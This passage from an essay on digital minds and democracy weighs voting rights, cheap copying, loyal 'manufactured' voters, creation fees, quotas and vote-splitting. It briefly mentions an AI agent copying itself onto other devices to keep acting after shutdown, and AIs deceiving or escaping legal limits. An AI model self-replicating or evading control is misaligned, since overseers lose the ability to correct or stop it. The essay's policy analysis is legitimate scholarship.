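Nobody knows how far digital minds would change the facts about reproduction, or what one would cost. Shiller calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A computer that ran a digital mind on the same power would use about $35 of electricity a year at the price Shiller assumes. That is a small fraction of what it costs to feed and house a person, but no such computer exists yet.

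The claim that equality would survive unchanged is harder to assess, because the case for equal votes may depend on facts about voters. A contributor to *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion of emulated human brains, argues that equal rights make sense for humans because their abilities, needs and desires are so similar, while emulated minds could vary far more. This is a poor objection to copies, which would resemble each other more than any two humans do. But if people deserve equal votes because each judges the common good separately, that similarity raises a doubt about whether forty million copies would do so, which would not arise with forty million ordinary children.

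Calo paired the rights to vote and to reproduce in The Boston Globe. The two are safe together only while reproduction is slow, which suggests that the danger comes from their combination.

Even if all the premises were true, it would not follow that creation is at fault. When a match burns down a barn, investigators blame the match and not the oxygen, because every barn contains oxygen. In a factory that keeps oxygen out, they would blame whoever let it in. The argument treats equal voting as a condition that was already there, like the oxygen in the barn, but votes for digital minds would be new too. If companies were already running hundreds of millions of digital minds when a legislature enfranchised them, the vote would be the new factor, and by the same reasoning it would be to blame.

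### Equal votes without cheap creation

Removing one condition at a time is a better way to compare them. If a digital voter cost as much as a child, and the lead among human voters could be anything up to 10 million either way, neither party would make a single digital voter unless winning were worth at least $4 trillion. In an election certain to be very close, with a lead of no more than 100,000, a prize of $40 billion would be enough. The race would disappear from most elections, but not necessarily all.

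However, many digital minds might already exist for other reasons. By Shiller's median projection, there could be hundreds of millions by 2040, and customers would pay for most of them. Suppose ten million digital companions in one country can vote and divide evenly between the parties. A company that could change their politics with a software update could give either party a lead of ten million votes, enough to guarantee victory in the model. The update would raise that party's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so it would be worth $5 billion, and the company could invite bids from both parties.

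If digital minds were expensive to create, that would stop parties from manufacturing voters, but parties could still compete to capture the digital voters that already exist. The cost of making a mind matters much less if someone can cheaply change its loyalties.

### Cheap creation without the vote

Cheap creation can also hurt humans when digital minds have no vote. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine a tax-funded universal basic income that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the money as humans do, and they multiply quickly, the government could soon be unable to pay.

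Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million humans $12,000 a year, $1.2 trillion in total, and then splits the same budget equally among humans and digital minds. With 10 billion digital minds, each recipient gets about $119 a year. If a copy costs $33 a year to run, digital minds can still profit by copying themselves until there are about 36 billion recipients and the payment has fallen to $33, enough to support a human for a day. Shulman and Bostrom add that distributing the money by how much it benefits each recipient would be no better for humans, since the same $33 would support a digital mind for a year.

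*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary for Arb Research, replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others can't claim, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. Humans could likewise receive more because they need more. In the example, the government could keep paying humans $12,000 and give each digital mind $33. Ten billion digital minds would add $330 billion to the budget, which a rich country might afford, but 36 billion digital minds would double the budget. Paying humans more protects their share for a while, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants.

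Another objection in the commentary is that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to support than humans. The objection is fair, and the example depends on this cost, since nobody could profit by making a copy that cost more to run than it received.

The harm in this example comes from combining cheap creation with a rule that gives something to every person, even though no digital mind votes and nobody designs anyone's opinions. Equal voting is another such rule, and so is apportioning seats in the US House of Representatives by population. Cheap creation is the common element in these cases, which is probably the best reason to blame it. But a country could also avoid these problems by changing each rule separately.

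Cheap digital workers could give their owners great political influence even if the law gave the workers no rights. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman calculates that capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 50,000 digital equivalents of a human brain for every living person. Working around the clock at $100 an hour, these would do roughly $44 billion worth of work a year per person at today's wages. This is an estimate of what physics allows, not a forecast, and wages would presumably collapse long before there were that many workers. But if a few people owned most of these workers, those owners would hardly need extra votes to be powerful.

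Some of this influence would come through campaigns and lobbying. In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, Schneier expects AI to help plan lobbying, and to poll voters, talk to them and raise money on a scale that humans can't match. He also expects an arms race as politicians adopt these tools. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) lists antitrust regulation, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI among the ways democracies are resisting the concentration of wealth and power, but none of these would change who can vote.

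Even so, influence is less reliable than votes. A lobbyist has to persuade an official, who may refuse. Economists have long wondered why companies spend so little on lobbying compared with the favours they seem to get, a puzzle named after Gordon Tullock. If money bought policy as dependably as votes win elections, companies would presumably spend much more. A party with a majority of the votes, by contrast, can take office even if nobody finds its arguments convincing, and courts and police have to treat its laws as valid. The strongest reason to blame the vote is that it gives lawful power to whichever side has the most voters.

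Without the vote, the digital minds themselves might be worse off. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* points out that protecting minds may be expensive even when copying them is cheap, so a state could run out of capacity to enforce their basic rights. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet market demand, and that the copies could become an enormous exploited underclass. They might outnumber humans many times over and still have no peaceful way to remove a government that ignored them.

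### Independent digital voters

Digital minds that can vote and are cheap to make could be dangerous even if nobody designs their loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest.

But numbers alone don't guarantee that humans would lose control. Suppose 100 million humans share an electorate with 900 million digital minds who each vote as if by tossing a coin. The digital votes would almost cancel out, typically leaving one side ahead by around 30,000. If humans favoured a party by 4 million votes, that party would win. But if 56% of the digital minds favoured a policy, their margin of 108 million votes would pass it even if every human opposed it.

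Digital minds could easily agree this much without anyone planning it. Most of them might want cheaper electricity or a law against deleting them. Caviola and Saad's survey of experts includes the consideration that digital minds may behave very similarly because they share training data, architectures or constraints.

A digital majority of this kind would be less clearly wrong. If the minds have real interests and formed their own opinions, humans would be like any other permanent minority, with good reason to want constitutional protection but not to call the election a fraud. Many humans would still find the prospect alarming, and eliminating partisan design would not prevent such a majority.

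It also would not necessarily prevent a race between parties. A party could interview a thousand existing digital minds, choose its most devoted supporter and pay to have it copied. Nobody would have engineered that supporter's opinions, but its copies would probably be as useful as minds designed to be loyal. A weak preference would be worth much less, since in the model, copies that split 60 to 40 would only just repay their cost. A party therefore needs predictable loyalty, which it can get by selection as well as by design.

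The arms race requires digital voters to have equal votes, be cheap to create and be predictably loyal, so it has no single source. There are still reasons to emphasize one condition over another. Cheap creation contributes to the widest range of harms, including many that don't involve elections. The vote makes a digital majority harder to resist, because even its opponents have to obey a government it lawfully elects. These reasons don't settle which of the two a country could control more easily.

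### Whose judgement an engineered vote expresses

A party that built one loyal voter would hardly affect an election, but it might still wrong that voter. Human parents also try to pass on their politics, and nobody discounts a woman's vote because she votes as her mother taught her. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar comparison when they ask whether people may design digital minds to support the rights of existing humans. They note that all cultures pass on values through education, dialogue and admonishment. Genetically engineering a child to have certain inclinations would be more controversial, partly because it bypasses the child's own mind, whereas a child who is taught can argue back.

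Shulman and Bostrom suggest two reasons why engineering preferences might be more acceptable in digital minds than in humans. First, programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Second, engineered desires might make a human miserable by conflicting with her deeper inclinations, but a designer might be able to give a digital mind a more unified character.

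Neither reason does much to justify building in loyalty to a political party. Programmers may have to give a digital voter some preferences, but party loyalty needn't be one of them. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be reasonable to pick the preferences with better consequences, but party loyalty mainly helps the party. A unified character might spare the voter some distress, but it would also remove the conflicting inclinations that lead some children of partisans to change sides.

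*Artificial Persons* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person needs the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, a view of what makes life worthwhile. *Artificial Persons* argues that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. It denies that current systems have these capacities, and it rejects simply extending human rights and responsibilities to artificial persons, who would differ from humans in many ways.

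For Rawls, having a conception of the good includes being able to revise it. A loyal digital voter might have this ability in most areas of its life, and be a person by Rawls's standard, even if its maker had left it unable to change how it votes. Its vote might then fail to express its own judgement.

One way to tell is to ask what would change the voter's mind. A human partisan may vote the same way for fifty years and still leave if her party starts a war she opposes. A digital mind loyal to the party itself would never leave, so its vote would not depend on how well the party had governed. A party would therefore most like to manufacture the votes that least express the voter's own judgement.

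Another doubt about copying is that the extra copies add votes but hardly any judgement, even if the template thinks for itself. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. If 1,001 people each have a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority has about a 74% chance of being right. If 1,001 copies all reason in the same way from the same information, the majority still has only a 51% chance.

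Votes also protect people's interests, however, and a digital mind could have interests wherever its opinions came from. It would then have a reason to want a vote, but only if it could use the vote to protect itself. Bostrom and Shulman say that designing an AI's motives is not generally wrong, but they warn that an AI's informed consent may not protect it if the consent was engineered. An engineered vote has the same weakness, because a mind that always supports the party that plans to delete it gets very little protection from voting.

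Letting officials discount any vote they thought wasn't independent enough would still be dangerous. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting while claiming to measure their competence. Evidence that a maker had fixed a voter's loyalty would be a much narrower reason for concern than an official's opinion of how well the voter thinks.

Companies could interfere with digital minds' political judgement without favouring a party. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes pressure on developers to train AI systems to express a preference for servitude or to disagree with digital rights. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses wrongful disenfranchisement using the example of Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles that of an ordinary human adult. She can't vote or own property, and her maker doesn't let her develop political views,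 because it wants to avoid angering any of its users.

If it wrongs Emma to stop her from forming political views, giving her a ballot and a party's views would hardly be an improvement, because somebody else would still decide how she voted. The most direct remedy would be to let her reconsider her loyalty to the party, since taking away her ballot would leave her as powerless as she was before she had it. But if her designer had succeeded in making her loyal, she might reach the same answer every time she reconsidered.

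### Calo, Balkin and the case for AI freedom

Calo leaves his paradox unresolved and does not say whether copying or voting is to blame. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) replies to the article in which the paradox appears but doesn't discuss the paradox or voting. Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, agrees with Calo that the law was still a long way from treating robots as self-conscious holders of rights, but he objects to Calo's method of identifying a technology's "essential qualities" and asking how the law should respond.

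Balkin thinks those qualities depend too much on how people use the technology. He says people might once have called phoning from outside the home an essential feature of a mobile phone, but by 2015, thirty years later, this was no longer the main use. The effects people attribute to technology often come from relations between people, including relations of power. For digital voters, this suggests that the danger depends on who makes the minds, who controls them and what the law gives each one, rather than on cheap creation alone.

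Balkin also describes a "substitution effect", in which people treat robots as special-purpose human beings. They may treat a robot as a person in one setting and as an object in another, and switch when it suits them. He predicts that owners will take credit for the benefits their robots produce and deny responsibility for the harm. A party with digital voters would be tempted to do something similar, describing them as independent citizens when it registered them and as its property when it decided whether to delete them.

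This blames the party rather than creation or the vote. That makes sense for voters that a party orders in bulk, but it is less helpful for digital minds that copy themselves and act for their own reasons, a case Balkin had set aside.

Advocates of AI freedom argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own themselves, hold property and make contracts. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer, is that this would make people safer, because an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive them or try to escape. Critics answer that a capable AI will look for ways around whatever legal limits remain.

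Some advocates would give digital minds economic rights similar to those of companies but postpone the question of voting, because nobody yet knows how to stop copied minds from flooding an election. The delay would prevent a race to create voters while it lasted, but free digital minds could still become rich, lobby governments and pay for more copies of themselves.

If self-owning digital minds later got the vote, they would be harder for a party to manage, because it could not delete them after an election, retrain them against their will or keep them in its data centre. But the party could still design them to be loyal before they became free, and voters designed never to want to leave would gain little from being free to do so.

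## Limits on creating digital minds

Freeing loyal digital voters from their maker achieves little if the maker designed them never to want to leave. A country could act earlier by limiting the number or kinds of digital minds people may create, or by setting the price of creating them. Most such limits would also affect people who only want a tutor or a companion.

### Fees and bonds

In the two-party model, an extra vote is worth $500 and a copy costs $99 to run while it waits to register, so a creation fee of $401 would be enough to stop a party from making more copies. Closer elections would need a higher fee, such as $4,901 where an extra vote is worth $5,000.

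A fee that was too low might not save the parties any money. A fee of $200 per voter would reduce the most voters a party could sensibly make from about 100 million to about 33 million. But if the race worked like an all-pay auction, two equal parties would still spend an average of $10 billion between them, the full value of the prize. About two-thirds of that would go to the treasury, giving the government a financial reason to let the race continue.

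Ordinary buyers would pay the fee too. Someone who keeps a digital companion for ten years might not mind paying $401, but a school probably wouldn't pay that for a tutor it needed for one term. The state could charge only the minds that register to vote, but that would be a poll tax, which the US Constitution forbids in federal elections.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might instead post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs. If a mind costs $33 a year to run, $1,100 invested at 3% above inflation would support it indefinitely. Including its share of the template, each voter would then cost a party $1,101 instead of $100. That is more than twice what its vote is worth in one election, but the voter could vote in later elections at no extra cost, and the party would recover its money after three elections.

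A bond would also protect the voter, because deleting the voter would no longer save its maker any money. This works only if the maker never gets the bond back. If the law allowed a refund when a mind ceased to exist, the party could delete each voter after polling day and recover $1,100. The party would lose only three years' interest, and its cost per voter would fall back to about $100.

### Quotas and who sets them

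Under a quota, the state would issue a fixed number of permits, and nobody could create a digital mind without one. In the model, any cap of 50 million voters per party or fewer stops the escalation. If each party could make only one million, it would spend $139 million instead of the $4 billion it spends on 40 million.

Officials could enforce a cap on each party only if they knew which minds were working for which party. A cap on each company would be easier to enforce, but a party could get around it by setting up more companies. A national cap avoids both problems but lets one side take most of the permits. If the state issued five million permits, with four million going to companies friendly to party A and the rest to companies friendly to party B, and every permit were used to make a loyal voter, A's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 65%. Auctioning the permits wouldn't help,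 since a party would pay up to $401 for each one and could outbid many people who wanted a digital mind for ordinary work.

The quota could also limit how many minds people create each year or how many exist at once. With an annual limit of one million, there could be 20 million digital voters after 20 years. A limit on the total would prevent this accumulation, but each old mind would take up a place that its maker might prefer to give to a new one.

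Either way, officials would have to count minds. *Artificial Persons* argues that there may be no clear answer to how many persons an AI system contains if it can copy itself at will and merge with its copies. A maker with one permit could let a mind split into a thousand, merge them before an inspection and split them again before an election. The quota would therefore have to apply to registered characters, as the electoral roll probably would.

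A governing party could also use the quota to help its allies. It might wait until friendly companies had created their digital minds, then announce a strict limit and give permits to every mind that already existed. Governments have often given pollution permits to existing polluters, usually to win their support. An independent commission could set the quota instead, or the law could require a two-thirds majority to change it. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise automated police and armies to prevent coups. The same arrangement might suit an office that controls the supply of voters.

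### Motives and designs

A ban on creating minds in order to win elections would, in principle, affect only people with that motive, but the motive could be hidden. A party is unlikely to order voters in its own name. A wealthy supporter could instead order a million digital tutors from a template he knew to be loyal to the party, rent them to schools for three years and say that he liked their patience. The tutors would really teach, which would give him an innocent explanation for creating them. If each earned more than its running costs, the votes would also cost the party nothing.

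England's 1695 law against splitting property also applied only when the purpose was to create votes, and the practice survived for almost two centuries. Prosecutors might have better evidence of purpose against a company that trained a template on a document describing a devoted partisan, but they would have much less against one that interviewed existing minds and copied the most loyal.

Officials could examine the mind itself instead of its maker's reasons for creating it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes minimum design standards for sentient digital minds, under which a mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its current circumstances. It also suggests banning some designs, such as simulations of living people who haven't consented. It argues that such rules shouldn't wait for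 agreement about which systems are conscious, since agreement is unlikely.

A mind that can speak freely, turn down unreasonable work and ask to leave a bad job would meet all three standards, but it could still vote for the same party at every election. To limit manufactured votes, a standard would also have to require that a mind be able to change its party. Officials might test copies of a template by showing them evidence that the party was corrupt or incompetent and checking whether their support fell. If the standard reduced loyalty to 60%, a net vote would cost $500 instead of $100. This would deter a party about as well as a $400 fee, without charging people who create tutors. The danger is that a government would decide which political convictions were too firm.

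Standards could also cover changes to existing minds. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to factions. Among other safeguards, they suggest restricting some mental modifications and letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later ones. That could stop a company from taking money to change the politics of ten million companions through a software update, because each companion's earlier state could veto the change. It would not help with a mind that was partisan from the start, because its earliest saved state would already be partisan.

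### Stopping creation for a time

A moratorium would stop everyone from creating digital minds for several years. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a worldwide one on "synthetic phenomenology", or artificial conscious experience, until 2050, because he is concerned about suffering rather than elections. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) recommends a similar moratorium on research that explicitly aims to create conscious AI. Governments could amend or repeal it before 2050 if they learned more. The paper cites a survey in which support among US adults for banning sentient AI rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023.

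Caviola and Saad surveyed experts about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Only eight of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. But Caviola and Saad told them to ignore whether anyone could enforce it, so their support is for an idealised policy. In their comments, some participants warned that countries outside the moratorium could move ahead, and that development might continue in secret.

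For elections, the main benefit of a delay would be time to write the rules before either party knew which side digital minds would favour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rivals can agree more easily on how to share power after advanced AI while none of them knows who will win. But a delay could make a later race larger. Participants in the survey warned that computing power would keep accumulating during a pause. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's chips could run nearly forty times as many digital minds in 2040 as in 2030, so a party that had to wait might be able to order far more at once.

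*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* argues that a ban is unlikely to start a race to evade it, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. The benefits would be much clearer if conscious AIs could vote, since in the example each loyal AI voter would be worth $500 to a party. A moratorium would therefore be easiest to maintain before any country gives digital minds the vote.

A ban on conscious AI might also miss some of the minds that matter. According to *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026), Metzinger himself accepts that consciousness could arise unintentionally as AI is made more capable. The ban also wouldn't cover persons without feelings, if such persons are possible, and they might still ask for the vote. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) objects that avoiding the research won't guarantee a good outcome, because the research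 could also produce better ways to tell which systems are conscious. An electoral authority would need those to distinguish real voters from imitations.

### The garden-debris test

Limits on creating digital minds would affect minds that want to copy themselves as well as companies that want to sell them. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such a limit by asking whether we would accept it for humans in similar circumstances. They imagine a reactor that turns garden debris into babies. At one baby every five minutes, a household could have about 105,000 children a year, far more than it could support. If bonds or quotas would be acceptable for such households, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as quickly.

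They also want any arrangement to follow principles such as substrate and ontogeny non-discrimination, under which two minds have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of or how they came to exist.

A limit can satisfy both principles, because they concern moral status and not every detail of treatment. Bostrom and Shulman say that the ease of copying digital minds may require different rules for their reproduction. The fairest limit would apply to anyone who can create people in minutes, whether those people are digital or biological.

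The test justifies a limit on very fast reproduction, but not a rule that stops a digital mind from having one child in thirty years. It is also based on the cost of supporting the children, which a creator who has posted a full bond has already covered. For elections, Shulman and Bostrom use a separate example in which humans can duplicate themselves, and they suggest changing the votes rather than restricting copying. Anyone who wants to protect elections by limiting creation has to argue that this would be better than changing the votes.

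Another objection is that these restrictions violate reproductive liberty. Governments have abused their power over reproduction. The law at issue in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the case Calo's AI relies on, provided for sterilising repeat offenders. A digital mind might value having descendants as much as any human does. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans as we are now.

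Bostrom and Shulman reply that some freedoms need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The comparison is less reassuring in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down many limits on political spending as violations of free speech. An argument based on what reproductive freedom protects seems more persuasive. A person has a strong interest in having a child, but the millionth copy of a digital mind adds very little to that interest, while adding as much to the creator's voting power as the first. A political party that commissions digital voters has no such interest even in the first copy.

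### Enforcing the limits

To enforce a creation limit directly, officials would have to find the minds. The difficulty depends on how much computing power each mind needs. On Shiller's figures, 40 million minds that each needed as much computing power as a human brain would draw about 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors, which would be very hard to hide. If each needed only as much as a small language model, they would draw about 13 megawatts and could fit in one modest data centre. Copies that were switched off would use almost no power.

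A digital mind that could copy itself might not stay in a data centre. One legal risk listed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is an AI agent that copies itself onto other machines, including small internet-connected devices, where the copies keep acting after someone shuts down the original. Regulators enforcing a permit system would then have no company to inspect.

Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. Their concern extends beyond elections, because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They compare the protection such minds would need with child protection services.

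The proposed digital inspector would forget everything except evidence of a crime. This would keep trade secrets and private letters from leaking, but computer owners and the digital minds running on their machines would lose the right to keep the inspector out. An inspector looking for manufactured voters might also have to examine how lawful voters think about politics, even in a country with secret ballots. A government could also change what counts as a crime, so that the inspector reported disloyalty as well as missing permits. If the inspector's code were public, the opposition would see the change but might not have the votes to stop it.

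Protecting elections would probably require much less surveillance. A manufactured voter is useful to a party only if it registers, so officials could ask every digital mind for a record of its lawful creation, much as they ask humans for proof of citizenship. They could reject a second mind that presented the same record. Police might still have to search private computers to protect minds from abuse, but not to keep the electoral roll accurate. The drawback is that digital minds would have to prove that their makers had obeyed the law.

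The same check would help with minds that a party had made abroad. A digital mind could be sent across a border in seconds, and Bostrom and Shulman note that organisations of minds with shared goals could spread across several countries and survive the actions of any one state. But each mind would have to join a country's electoral roll to vote there, and officials could refuse foreign minds that had no equivalent permit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that safety tests and welfare rights for AI would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored these measures could benefit. A country that limited the creation of minds without such an agreement might lose AI companies, but it could still control who voted in its elections.

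### Minds that already exist illegally

Suppose officials discover that a party has made 40 million digital minds without permits. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) explains why the officials could not treat these minds like companies. States create corporate persons and can dissolve them at their discretion, but natural persons have fundamental rights that no state may revoke. Switching off an AI that counted as a natural person would therefore need a justification. The lack of a permit is a poor one, particularly for anyone who accepts the ontogeny principle, which holds that how a mind came to exist makes no difference to its moral status.

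Officials could pause the minds instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the most advanced current AIs so that people could revive them later. They say saving early systems would let society deal with urgent safety problems first and compensate the systems afterwards. A pause until after an election might do a copy little harm, since it would experience no time passing. But a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from death, and the state would have a reason never to end the pause, since running 40 million copies would cost $1.3 billion a year.

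The state could also keep the copies running but limit their political power, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest. This would take away the votes the party had paid for. Punishing the copies might not work. The two point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause won't fear personal punishment, so sanctions may have to target the group's goals or whoever created it. Fining the party might not work either. In the example, secretly making 10 million voters gains a party $4 billion. If officials had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine would have to be at least $16 billion to deter it, and by the time it was caught, the party might be running the government.

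Disqualifying illegally created voters would deter a party only if officials found most of them. If a vote is worth $500 to the party and costs it $100, the party breaks even when officials disqualify 80% of its illegal voters. Inspectors searching data centres might not find that many, but a check at registration might catch enough of them because every voter would have to apply.

It is harder to say whether this would be fair. A discouraging comparison from human law is *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a state rule that put some children born outside marriage behind other children for compensation after their father's death at work. The court called penalising the child an ineffectual and unjust way to deter the parent. The garden-debris test seems to give the same answer for one illegal child from the reactor. The answer is much less clear for 40 million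 who reach voting age together and all support the man who made them, because refusing them the vote would also protect everyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the two principles may have to give way to the need for a social framework that most people can accept. That is realistic, but it lets existing voters' discomfort count against minds that have done nothing wrong. Like Emma, the imagined AI in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, an illegally made copy without a vote would have no say in the laws it lived under, because of something its maker did.

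A temporary loss of the vote would be easier to defend than a permanent one, but a patient party could make copies and wait for it to end. At 5% interest, a vote worth $500 in twenty years is worth about $188 today. If the state paid to keep the copies running in the meantime, making them would still be profitable.

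## Changing who votes and how votes are counted

A country could let people make as many digital minds as they liked but change how much each one counts in an election. A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of emulated minds, predicts that giving every copy a vote would force governments to ration copying, leading to either a huge majority of unlicensed copies with no vote or an illegal underworld that the state brutally repressed. If extra copies brought no extra voting power, governments would have one less reason to ration them.

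The race between parties depends on how much voting power one more copy adds. If a copy costs $100 and adds a fraction w of a vote, a full vote costs $100/w. A full vote is worth $500 to a party in the two-party model, so copies stop being worth making once w falls below one-fifth. Several rules would lower w that far, but they treat digital minds very differently, and some would also weaken human votes.

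### Denying the vote

If the law bars all digital minds from voting, making another copy adds no votes, however cheap it is. Officials don't have to count minds, trace the templates they were copied from or test anyone's loyalty. But a governing party that expected to gain from digital voters could still repeal the ban.

The moral objection is that some digital minds may have a good claim to vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* lists disenfranchisement as one of ten ways Emma's maker plausibly wrongs her. Emma lives under legal, political and economic rules she had no part in making. Rational agents with abilities like hers have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. Her maker sometimes promotes her welfare, but only when doing so is profitable.

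A maker could try to avoid the problem by designing Emma not to want a vote. But the same paper questions whether engineered consent can justify how a maker treats a mind, partly because the mind can't consent in advance to the process that produces its consent. It is also sceptical of the argument that mistreating Emma prevents something worse, since people have often harmed outsiders to protect their own group, though it doesn't rule that argument out.

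Preventing a race to create voters might justify denying digital minds the vote. Letting one digital mind, Emma, vote threatens nobody, but forty million copies of her could decide every election. Yet each copy could object to being excluded, just as Emma could, and correctly add that her own vote would hardly matter.

*Artificial Persons* goes further, arguing that an AI system with both of the capacities Rawls requires of a person would be entitled to "full political enfranchisement". It argues that examining such a system's inner life before letting it vote would be insulting, as it would be for a human. On this view, the law should presume that an agent is our equal if it seems as capable of moral and independent judgement as we are.

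That presumption would cause problems for an electoral office that received forty million applications from one data centre. However, *Artificial Persons* leaves open how many votes an entity that can split and merge should have. Its argument therefore counts against giving artificial persons no vote, but it doesn't show that each copy should have a full vote.

Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could claim a special privilege. Communities may be entitled to put their own members first, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But this wouldn't exclude digital minds that had become part of the community as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. We might have closer ties to them than to human strangers in distant countries. Forty million voters that a party kept in a data centre and ran only for elections would have a much weaker claim to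 membership, though the party could strengthen it by giving them jobs in the community.

Digital minds could also be represented politically without voting. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, of New York University, distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government should consider, from participants, who help make its decisions. Some people think animals should be stakeholders only, with humans deciding on their behalf. A legislature could likewise appoint a commissioner to speak for digital minds. This is harder to defend than a commissioner for animals, because a digital mind could say that it disagreed with the commissioner.

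### Private rights without the vote

Some advocates of AI freedom, including the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Salib and Goldstein base their argument on human safety, and it doesn't require giving AI systems the vote, so a country could grant all these rights and still have no digital voters.

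These rights would improve Emma's position considerably. She could charge for her work, save money and perhaps pay for the hardware she runs on. But she would depend on a parliament that other people elected. If it taxed digital minds at 90% to pay for a tax cut, they couldn't vote against the members responsible. A constitution could forbid such a tax, but digital minds couldn't vote on constitutional amendments either.

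Human societies have given people economic rights without the vote before. In nineteenth-century Britain, unmarried women could own property and make contracts, and had to pay taxes, but they couldn't vote for Parliament. Foreign residents are in a similar position in most countries today, though many can eventually become citizens. The British case shows that such an arrangement can last for generations, but it also suggests that people with property and obligations will keep asking for the vote and will have more money to campaign for it.

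Private rights could also start a race to create donors. Suppose the law lets each person donate up to $1,000 to a political campaign. A million copies with jobs and bank accounts could lawfully give $1 billion between them. A country that withheld the vote from copies would probably have to restrict their donations too, as the United States does for foreigners who aren't permanent residents.

### Dividing one vote among copies

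Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator share its vote with its copies, which would remove the gain from copying without leaving anyone entirely voteless. A voter and all its copies would together have only the voting power that the voter had alone. A party that spent $4 billion on forty million copies of one template would get one vote.

Under one version of vote division in *Ideas wanted*, anyone who makes a copy splits their own voting power with it. Total voting power stays the same, and the balance between parties changes only when somebody changes their mind.

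The law could instead divide each copy group's vote equally among its current members, but this would reward copying within the group. Suppose ten copies share a vote and one disagrees with the other nine. If that one makes ninety more copies of itself, it and its new copies will have 91% of the group's vote. If they had to split its original share, they would still have only 10%.

The contributor who proposed splitting votes would apply the rule to children as well as digital copies. A couple with four children would then have two votes to divide among six people, which few parents would accept. A country that applied the rule only to digital minds would have to justify the difference. The obvious justification is that an exact copy starts with its creator's opinions, while a child may never share them.

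This reason weakens as copies grow apart. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a mind that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. On Thursday it splits into another thousand, 200 of which then live separate lives. If every copy gets a vote, the mind can multiply its votes by splitting just before an election. But sharing one vote among the copies leaves the 200 badly underrepresented unless they merge again, which for them might be like dying.

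The law could give a copy its own vote once it differed enough from the others. Another contributor to *Ideas wanted* objects that any required percentage of difference would be too easy to hack. A party could give one copy a love of opera and another an interest in gardening without changing their party loyalty. If only political differences counted, a copy would have to disagree with the other copies to earn a full vote, although identical twins face no such requirement. One participant says that if a government required children to differ from their parents so that they would vote differently, it might as well abolish voting and set the policy itself.

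Near-copies cause the same trouble from the start. If a slightly changed template counted as legally new, a party could make a separate one for each voter. Running a voter for three years costs $99, so this would be worthwhile whenever a new variation cost less than $401. Software could probably produce one for much less.

Officials could trace each mind's ancestry instead of measuring how different it was. This would catch the variations, but also nearly everyone else. If ten million companions were based on one company's model, they would all share one vote, including the digital husband of a lifelong socialist and the digital mother of a conservative mayor.

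A less severe rule would let a copy group's voting power grow with the square root of its size, so a hundred copies would have ten votes between them and ten thousand would have a hundred. At $100 a copy, a party would stop at six copies of each template, because a seventh would add only about 0.196 of a vote, or $510 per full vote. Copies that had come to differ would have more say than if they shared one vote, but a party could still evade the rule by making cheap variations of a template.

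Minds made from scratch don't fit the rule, because the company that makes them has no vote to share. The state could give each new template one vote, but it would again have to decide what counts as new. Or it could require a human sponsor to give up part of their vote for each new mind. A party would then gain nothing by asking its supporters to sponsor its voters while those supporters were alive. But if a digital mind kept its share after its sponsor died, a supporter who had given up half a vote could leave that half to the party indefinitely.

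### Votes worth less than one

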